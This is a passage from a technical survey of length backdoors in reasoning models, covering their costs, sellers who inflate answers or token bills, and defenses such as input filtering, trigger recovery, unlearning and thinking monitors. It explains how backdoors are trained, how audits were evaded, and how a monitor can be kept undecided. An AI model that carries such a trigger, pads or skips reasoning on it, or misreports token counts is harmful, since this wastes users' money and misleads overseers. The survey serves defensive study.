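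The attack works with any prompt that produces long outputs, so a prompt that triggers a backdoor that lengthens reasoning might work too. The papers on BadReasoner, BadThink and the Deadlock Attack measured only single outputs. Their token counts show how much extra work a request creates, but not whether other users of a batched server would notice a delay.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

Under per-token billing, the account holder pays. Attackers who send triggers from their own accounts pay for the extra tokens themselves, and the provider earns money from those tokens unless it runs short of capacity. But a developer who pays by the token and offers an application for free or at a fixed price must cover any extra tokens its users trigger. Feiglin and colleagues relate this to "denial of wallet", an attack that drains the victim's budget.

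With a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost. Such plans often limit the number of messages rather than tokens. *ReasoningBomb*, by Liu and colleagues, points out that an attacker therefore does the most damage by making each message as expensive as possible. Ordinary use can already exceed the fee. The news site Forkast quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who used $110.42 worth of Claude Fable 5 tokens in one day on a $100-a-month plan. Anthropic's own cost may have been much lower than this list price.

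Organizations that host a model themselves pay for the hardware and electricity. They are also the most likely victims of a length backdoor, since they may download a model that someone else has altered. Generating BadThink's 9,700 extra tokens would use about 0.08 kilowatt-hours at the rate measured in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, which costs roughly one cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Generating them would take more than four minutes at the speed measured for the Deadlock Attack. These figures come from different models and machines, but they suggest that lost hardware time matters more than electricity.

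People who run models on their own hardware can waste energy even without an attack. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that a model with 0.8 billion parameters used about 10 times as much energy per prompt as similar models because it uses extended reasoning by default. The paper recommends turning extended reasoning off for tasks that don't need it.

A backdoor that makes a model skip thinking saves money for whoever pays for the tokens. A provider that charges a flat subscription could profit from shorter thinking, but it would not need a trigger, because it could lower the thinking setting for everyone.

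### Sellers who gain from longer answers

A seller that charges by the token earns more when the model writes more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways for a dishonest seller to lengthen answers, including a length backdoor. To build the backdoor, they trained a LoRA adapter on clean samples and on triggered ones whose answers begin with a fixed long passage, much as BadThink's traces do. The seller adds the trigger, which the customer never sees, to whichever requests it chooses.

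The backdoor lengthened answers the most on all four models tested, and average accuracy barely changed, from 77.9% to 77.3%. But a language model judge rated only 25% of the responses as natural. A hidden instruction to answer at length also made outputs more than 10 times as long, and the judge rated 97% of those as natural. Since sellers already control the hidden instructions, they have little reason to plant a backdoor.

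The largest increase in these tests was 720-fold, again because the baseline was short. Outputs were capped at 4,096 tokens, so the normal answers in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens.

When the reasoning is hidden, a seller could also bill for tokens that the model never wrote. *CoIn* (2025) proposed an audit in which the seller commits to a record of the reasoning and an outside auditor checks whether sampled parts of it fit the answer. The paper reported detecting up to 94.7% of inflated counts. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then passed CoIn's checks by repeating genuine parts of the reasoning. This inflated the count by 1,469% on average, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into about $1,569. Against another audit, they could overstate the count by 51% even when the customer saw the full reasoning, because the same text can be split into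 tokens in different ways.

Overstating the token count is cheaper for the seller than using a length backdoor, because a backdoored model still has to generate every token. But if an auditor could reliably verify the count, only tokens the model had generated would pass the audit. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a seller can insert a request for longer thinking without faking any tokens. The extra tokens from a length backdoor would also be real, so they would pass the audit too.

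### What wrong answers cost

When a backdoor makes a model skip its reasoning, the extra errors can cost more than the saved tokens. In the revised BoT experiments, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, when triggered, wrote about 2,900 fewer tokens per MATH-500 problem and got about 26 more problems wrong per 100. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's price, which is very high for such a small model, the shorter output saves $11.60 per 100 problems, or about 45 cents per additional wrong answer. At that price, skipping the reasoning saves money overall only if each additional wrong answer costs less than 45 cents.

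Long reasoning can also cause errors. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after each step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They call it "harmful overthinking" when the model could have given the right answer earlier but ended with a wrong one. This happened to Qwen3 on 22.1% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and on 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems. If Qwen3 had stopped at its first correct answer each time, it would have scored 77.9% on GPQA instead of 55.8%, and 91.7% on AIME instead of 58.3%.

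These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons a solution it has found rather than guessed. GPQA is multiple choice, and a model that must answer after each of more than 100 steps will sometimes guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because, in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common when models wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list. The AIME result is also uncertain, since all of Qwen3's percentages there would fit a sample of only 12 problems.

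In the image tests, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for two steps cut the average reasoning trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1% and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. The best stopping point was the first correct answer, but identifying it requires already knowing the solution.

Caldarella and colleagues show that a model left to think longer can lose a correct answer, but they did not attack their models. An attacker who lengthens the reasoning may give the model more chances to do so. The effect also depends on whether the extra text consists of useful checks, as in BadReasoner, or filler, as in BadThink.

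### Incidents and tests on live services

None of the papers on length backdoors discussed here reports an attack on a live service using such a backdoor, or an outage caused by one. Their evidence consists of token counts and some running times from models that the researchers controlled.

Researchers have tried prompt-only attacks on commercial models. OverThink lengthened the reasoning of several. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu and colleagues tested their puzzles on Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and open reasoning models, which produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens. Liu and colleagues kept the experiments small to avoid disrupting any service, and their figures for lost capacity come from a simulation. Wang and colleagues measured real delays, but on their own servers.

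In their survey of resource consumption, Zhang and colleagues describe an overload that was not an attack. They write that DeepSeek-R1's launch disrupted the service because it drew heavy traffic and the model's reasoning needed much more computing than expected. Their source, a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is weak support for this explanation.

Live services provide more evidence about inflated output. Chen and colleagues sent questions to 15 commercial services, with and without an added request for a longer answer. If a service is already lengthening its answers, the request should have little effect. They flagged seven services. In their laboratory tests, they flagged fewer than 2% of honest services, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all seven. But the result does not show that any of the seven used a backdoor, because a model that is wordy by default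 might look the same, and their definition covers any undisclosed lengthening, even when the provider means to improve the answers.

The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that length backdoors are not in use. An attack that raised a service's load by 2% would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary rise in traffic, and an operator who did not suspect the model would have little reason to investigate.

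## Detecting, limiting and removing a length backdoor

Most defenses tried against length backdoors have failed. Only one method reliably removed such a backdoor. It first recovers the trigger, and Li and colleagues have demonstrated it only on models that write summaries. Simpler checks, such as looking for odd lengths in a training set, might catch several published attacks, but no one tested these checks in the papers that introduced the attacks.

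### Odd lengths in the training data

The owner of a training set can look for poisoned samples before training. BoT's poisoned samples all have an empty thinking block, so a short script would find them if every other sample contains reasoning. BadThink's samples are harder to separate by length alone. An added passage of about 5,000 tokens would stand out on a grade-school problem but less so among solutions to competition problems, so a filter should compare each trace with others for similar questions. The attacker can also use a shorter passage, which is harder to spot but adds fewer tokens.

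A filter that considers only length would miss the samples that Li and colleagues poisoned. Their collection of legal cases has 1,129 requests for a short summary, with answers averaging 30 tokens, and 1,129 requests for a long one, with answers averaging 157 tokens. Poisoning 2% of the short requests gives about 23 of them a long summary, which looks like any other long summary in the set.

A better check would look for phrases that go together with unusual lengths. Among requests of the same kind, the owner could calculate for each phrase $w$

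$$d(w) = \overline{\log |y|}_{\text{with } w} - \overline{\log |y|}_{\text{without } w}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the target output and the bar denotes an average. The attacker puts the trigger in every poisoned sample and changes the length in every one, so the trigger should score far from zero. Phrases that occur mainly in hard questions would also score high, and someone would have to review the list. The check would also work less well if many clean samples contain the trigger.

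### Filtering the input

A service can also inspect each request for a trigger. ONION, a filter designed for this purpose, removes one token at a time and measures how much more natural the remaining text becomes:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x_{\setminus i})$$

PPL is perplexity, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. A stray token makes a text improbable, so removing it lowers the perplexity and gives the token a high score. When Zhu and colleagues tried ONION against BoT, it found most triggers made of random tokens but only 7% of triggers that were ordinary phrases. An ordinary phrase fits its surroundings, so removing one of its words usually makes the text less natural. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often ONION flagged clean inputs, which makes its success with random tokens hard to judge.

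Randomly altering the input worked better against the prompt-only version of BoT, which adds an optimized suffix to the question. Zhu and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of the input, changes some characters in each copy and combines the results. Changing 2% or 5% of the characters reduced the attack's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 97% to between 4% and 22.5%, depending on the kind of change. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 100% to between 14.2% and 84.6%. Zhu and colleagues call this a moderate reduction, which understates the result for the larger model. However, they used ten copies, so a service would have to run the model ten times per request. They also do not report whether the model still answered the altered questions correctly.

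Attackers can reuse these suffixes, so services have good reason to filter them out. Suffixes that Zhu and colleagues optimized on ten MATH-500 problems also emptied the thinking block on 92% to 98% of the other 490. Suffixes made on two DeepSeek-R1 models worked on 75% to 94% of MATH-500 problems when tried on a third model.

### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data and doesn't know which trigger to look for. BAIT, a scanner for backdoored language models, works backwards from the output, looking for a fixed target text that an attacker may have trained the model to write. Zhu and colleagues ran it on 24 models with the BoT backdoor, and it failed to detect them reliably. BoT's triggered answers differ from question to question and share only an empty thinking block.

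BAIT might do better against BadThink. If every poisoned trace begins with the same passage, as the description of BadThink implies, BAIT would have a fixed target of several thousand tokens to find. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The Deadlock Attack should be easy to find for anyone who has the original model. It overwrites a single entry in the embedding table, so comparing the two tables would reveal the trigger, and restoring the old entry would remove the attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* suggests finding and unlearning such entries but does not test this. The comparison would be less clear if the attacker had also fine-tuned the rest of the table and presented the result as an improved model.

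### Further training without the trigger

Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, but this may not remove a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 50 clean samples left BoT's success rate almost unchanged. Yi and colleagues tested BadReasoner against fine-tuning on 100 new clean samples, with the same training settings as for the attack, and the reasoning traces still grew longer with each repetition of the trigger.

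Clean samples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model to respond to it normally. Fine-tuning would be even less likely to affect the Deadlock Attack, because LoRA usually doesn't change the embedding table. But 50 or 100 samples is very little training, and fine-tuning on many thousands might weaken the other backdoors more.

Zhu and colleagues designed a more specific treatment, thinking recovery training, which teaches a model to resume its thinking after skipping it. The training examples have the form

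$$x \;\longrightarrow\; \langle\;\rangle\; \hat{y}\; \langle r \rangle\; y$$

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on a mix of normal examples and examples with two thinking blocks. Each two-block example starts with the question $x$, an empty thinking block and the beginning of an answer $\hat{y}$, which breaks off at a random point. A full thinking block with the trace $r$ and the complete answer $y$ follow.

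| How the attack skips the thinking | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Empty block inserted through the template | 100% | 71.2% |
| Optimized suffix | 100% | 76.8% |
| BoT backdoor | 100% | 98.2% |

The backdoor's 98.2% success rate means that the model almost never resumed its thinking after skipping it, provided that Zhu and colleagues counted resumed thinking as a failed attack. They must have done so for the template, because it puts an empty thinking block before every answer and its success rate still fell to 71.2%. If they instead counted every empty block as a success for the backdoor, the 98.2% could include some recoveries.

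The recovery examples, like ordinary clean samples, do not contain the trigger. They teach the model what to do after an empty block on a normal question, while the backdoor has taught it to answer directly when the trigger is present. The test covers only one small model, so larger ones might respond differently.

### Recovering the trigger

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published their attack on summary length together with a defense. When the trigger was "briefly" instead of the usual "tersely", two Qwen3 models wrote 6.8 and 7.1 times as much about legal cases. Words such as "succinctly" and "compactly" also set off the backdoor. Without a trigger, most of the poisoned models wrote summaries within 10% of the length of a clean model's, so checking their normal output would reveal little.

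The defense searches for a phrase $z$ that makes the summaries longer than they should be. In slightly simplified notation, it maximizes

$$J(z) = \Delta L(z) - \lambda\, C(z), \qquad \Delta L(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(|M(x_j \oplus z)| - l_j\Big)$$

Here $|M(x_j \oplus z)|$ is the length of the model's summary of document $x_j$ when the instruction contains $z$, and $l_j$ is the length of a proper short summary. The defender needs a small set of documents with short and long summaries, but not the model's training data.

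The term $C(z)$ penalizes words that openly ask for a long answer. Ten such words, including "exhaustive" and "prolong", made even clean models write 5.5 to 8.3 times as much, so a search based only on length mostly finds them instead of a hidden trigger. Li and colleagues compare how $z$ changes the model's activations with how an open request for a long summary changes them. $C(z)$ is high when the two changes point in the same direction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

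The search first scores every English token in the vocabulary, about 41,000 for Qwen3 and 53,000 for Gemma 3. It keeps the ten best, adds another token to each, tries the tokens in different orders and repeats this until a round improves the score by less than 10%. If the best phrase lengthens the summaries by more than a threshold, the defender declares the model poisoned. To choose the threshold, the layer to measure and $\lambda$, Li and colleagues make ten copies of the suspect model and plant a known length backdoor in five.

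The table adds up their results for four models and two datasets.

| Result | Search for length alone | Search with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged | 190 of 190 | 183 of 190 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 66 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| One-word trigger recovered | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Three-word trigger, tokens recovered | 87 of 240 | 212 of 240 |
| "Briefly" as trigger, tokens recovered | 0 of 80 | 65 of 80 |

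The first row omits ten models for which the paper prints 100 detections, presumably a misprint for 10. The paper describes the recovery figures as numbers of runs, but their totals fit a count of tokens, so some recovered triggers were probably incomplete.

The penalty makes the search much more useful, but 13 false alarms among 80 clean models is still a high rate. If one in a hundred downloaded models were poisoned, only about one alarm in 18 would be correct. A defender should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to examine the recovered phrase.

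Finding the exact trigger is also harder than noticing that something is wrong. In one poisoned model, the penalty moved the main word of the trigger from 150th place to 7th. But more than 3,000 other tokens lengthened that model's summaries by about 200 tokens or more, above the threshold of 170. Either the backdoor had spread far beyond its trigger, or almost any unfamiliar word in the instruction made this model write more.

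### Unlearning it

Once they had a likely trigger, Li and colleagues added it to 150 clean requests for short summaries and 150 for long ones, then lightly fine-tuned the model with the original summaries as targets. Before fine-tuning, the attacker's actual trigger made summaries up to 7.3 times as long. Afterwards, it made them 1.00 to 1.14 times as long, which is close to the result for clean models. The fine-tuning had used the recovered trigger, not the attacker's, so small errors in the recovery did little harm.

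The unlearning results cover two neutral triggers but not "briefly". They don't show whether the treatment would also correct the model's response to "succinctly" and other synonyms. The treatment also used more samples than the failed attempts to remove BoT and BadReasoner. Fine-tuning on the same 300 samples without the recovered trigger would show how much of the improvement came from knowing the trigger.

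### Using the search on a reasoning model

The search takes a long time even for summaries. Scoring each individual token once takes 12 to 17 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on one data-center graphics card. Finding a three-token trigger takes about 51 times as long as that scoring pass, and choosing the settings takes 210 times as long as the pass. The whole procedure therefore takes two to three days on one card, or five to seven hours on ten. Most of that time goes into generating text. If a reasoning model wrote ten times as much per question, the same search would take about a month on one card.

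A defender would also need examples of short and long thinking on the same questions to calculate the penalty. Hybrid models could supply them. For other models, the defender might compare easy questions with hard ones. Sheng and colleagues found an internal direction associated with longer thinking. A penalty could use it, though nobody appears to have tried this. Li and colleagues also removed randomness from the model's choice of tokens, but reasoning models usually run with some. This randomness makes trace lengths vary between runs, so the search would need several runs per phrase to tell a trigger from chance.

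Finding a backdoor like BoT would require searching for phrases that shorten the output. Li and colleagues describe how to reverse their formula to do this, but they tested only the version that finds phrases that lengthen answers. In a reasoning model, the reversed search should measure the whole output as well as the thinking block.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models more concise. A simple reward for an output $y$ might be

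$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}(\text{the answer is correct}) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $\alpha$ sets the price of each token. None of the papers on BoT, BadReasoner, BadThink, the Deadlock Attack or long summaries tests this as a cure. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* mentions rewards for brevity as a way to reduce ordinary overthinking, but its own tests use only methods that leave the weights unchanged.

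A length penalty would probably have the same weakness as clean fine-tuning. If no training question contains the trigger, the model never writes a padded trace during training, so it is never penalized for one. A developer who knows the trigger could add it to the training questions, but could then also use the simpler treatment that worked for summaries. Against BoT, a length penalty would be counterproductive because it rewards the model for writing less.

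### Asking the model to be concise

Yi and colleagues added a standing instruction to answer as concisely as possible. The five BadReasoner models still wrote 2.4 to 2.8 times as much on GSM8K with two repetitions of the trigger as they did without the trigger. Yi and colleagues suggest that the backdoor takes precedence over the instruction. However, the instruction also changed the average length of normal outputs by at most 10 tokens. Those outputs were already shorter than 175 tokens per problem, so there was little to cut. The instruction shortened the longer, triggered outputs by 4% to 16%. A model with reasoning traces of normal length would make a fairer test.

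*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* tested the Deadlock Attack against two prompts that ask for brief reasoning and against NoThinking, a method that bypasses the thinking block. On GSM8K, every output from all four models still reached the cap of 4,000 tokens. NoThinking's failure suggests that the loop can continue outside the thinking block. If so, software has to end the whole response, because closing the block won't stop the loop.

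It could do so when it detects that the text is repeating. The paper argues that such a check would slow down every request and that a more advanced attack could avoid literal repetition. The second objection is stronger, because checking recent text against earlier text takes very little computing compared with running a model of several billion parameters. A check on the model's activations might also catch loops with varied wording, since *Circular Reasoning* found signs of looping there before the text repeated.

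### Judging a trace by its style

Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell BadThink's traces from normal ones using six measures of style: variety of vocabulary, average word length, the share of common function words, the average and spread of sentence length, and the share of punctuation. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time when the attack repeated the original reasoning and 66.7% of the time when it used the optimized passage, compared with about 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimized passage is much harder to detect.

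These percentages equal 8 out of 9 and 6 out of 9, so the test may have included only nine traces. If so, the results for the two kinds of attack differ by two traces. Guessing by coin flip would get at least six of nine right about a quarter of the time, and at least eight right 2% of the time. The result for repeated text would then be fairly good evidence that a classifier can detect it, but the result for optimized text would be almost no evidence.

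The classifier also doesn't use the most obvious feature, the length of the trace. BadThink made traces at least seven times as long on average, so a token count would probably have separated most of these traces from normal ones for the same questions. Length may have affected the result indirectly, because longer texts repeat more words and so have a less varied vocabulary by this measure.

### Caps and monitors for long traces

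A generation cap limits every long output, whatever the trigger, even if nobody has detected the backdoor. But the same cap applies to easy and hard questions. BadThink's typical triggered response has about 10,000 tokens, while the unmodified 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 normally writes about 12,000 on an AIME problem. A cap low enough to stop the attack would therefore also cut off normal answers to hard problems.

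Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring the number of tokens per request and raising an alert when it jumps while the answers stay correct. They did not test such alerts. To work well, an alert would need an estimate of the normal trace length for that question. The estimate should come from a separate, clean model, since the trigger might also raise the backdoored model's estimate.

Monitoring of Thought, a tool built by Zhu and colleagues, ends thinking early based on the content of the reasoning instead of its length. A monitor (GPT-4o mini in their tests) first assesses whether the question needs much thought. If not, the software inserts an empty thinking block. Otherwise, the monitor checks the reasoning every 200 tokens and closes the block when the reasoning is sufficient, circular or too detailed for the question.

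The table shows relative changes for ordinary DeepSeek-R1 models. The last column includes the price of the monitor.

| Model size | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −72% | +7.6% | −69% | +15.3% | −57% |
| 7 billion | −69% | +1.5% | −60% | +11.8% | −49% |
| 14 billion | −70% | +0.4% | −55% | +5.3% | −41% |
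| 32 billion | −74% | +1.2% | −63% | +1.0% | −55% |

The savings were large, and accuracy did not fall. The accuracy gains on AIME are less certain because the test has only 30 problems. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a relative gain of 5.3% means about one more problem solved.

None of these models had a backdoor, and the method would probably work better against some attacks than others. BadReasoner puts its redundant checks after a correct solution, so a monitor could close the block at that point with little loss. BadThink puts its filler first, so if the monitor closes the block during the filler, the model has to answer before it has done any useful reasoning. Closing the block may not help at all against the Deadlock Attack.

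The monitor also becomes expensive when it fails to stop a trace. It reads the whole trace again at each check, so with $N$ checks, 200 tokens apart, it reads

$$200 \cdot \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. On AIME, it needed only three to eight checks on average. A trace of 10,000 tokens would need 50 checks, and the monitor would read 255,000 tokens. At the prices that Zhu and colleagues assume, the monitor would cost about 10 cents and the trace itself about 2 cents. An attacker who can keep the monitor undecided would therefore do more damage with it than without it, unless the service limits the number of checks or reuses earlier work.

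A version that uses less compute replaces the monitor with a rule that counts phrases such as "alternatively" and "another approach" and closes the block when there are too many. In a test on the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, this rule also saved many tokens without lowering accuracy. It might catch BadReasoner's extra checks, which often begin with stock phrases, but BadThink's filler doesn't have to contain any.

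### Checking for missing reasoning

A cap does nothing against BoT, because an answer of 18 tokens is well below any cap. A service would need a lower limit instead, and a sensible limit depends on the question. It could flag a response if

$$|r| + |y| < m(x)$$

where $|r|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the trace and the answer, and $m(x)$ is the least that the model should write for question $x$. Counting the answer avoids false alarms when the model reasons there instead of in the thinking block. For a question about the capital of France, $m(x)$ should be close to zero, while a competition problem may need thousands of tokens. The first step of Monitoring of Thought already judges whether a question needs deep thinking, so the same monitor could help to set $m(x)$.

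The papers do not test a check like this. Flagging empty thinking blocks should be enough against BoT as published. But an attacker could evade this by training the model to write a few sentences of filler, or enough to exceed $m(x)$. The service would then have to check whether the output contains steps that lead to the answer, which again requires a capable monitor.

The service must also decide what to do with a flagged response. Running the same model on the same input would probably set off the backdoor again. The software could instead block the closing delimiter for the first few hundred tokens, but a backdoored model might fill that space with text that doesn't help it solve the problem. Sending the question to a different model is safer, and each false alarm then requires one extra response.
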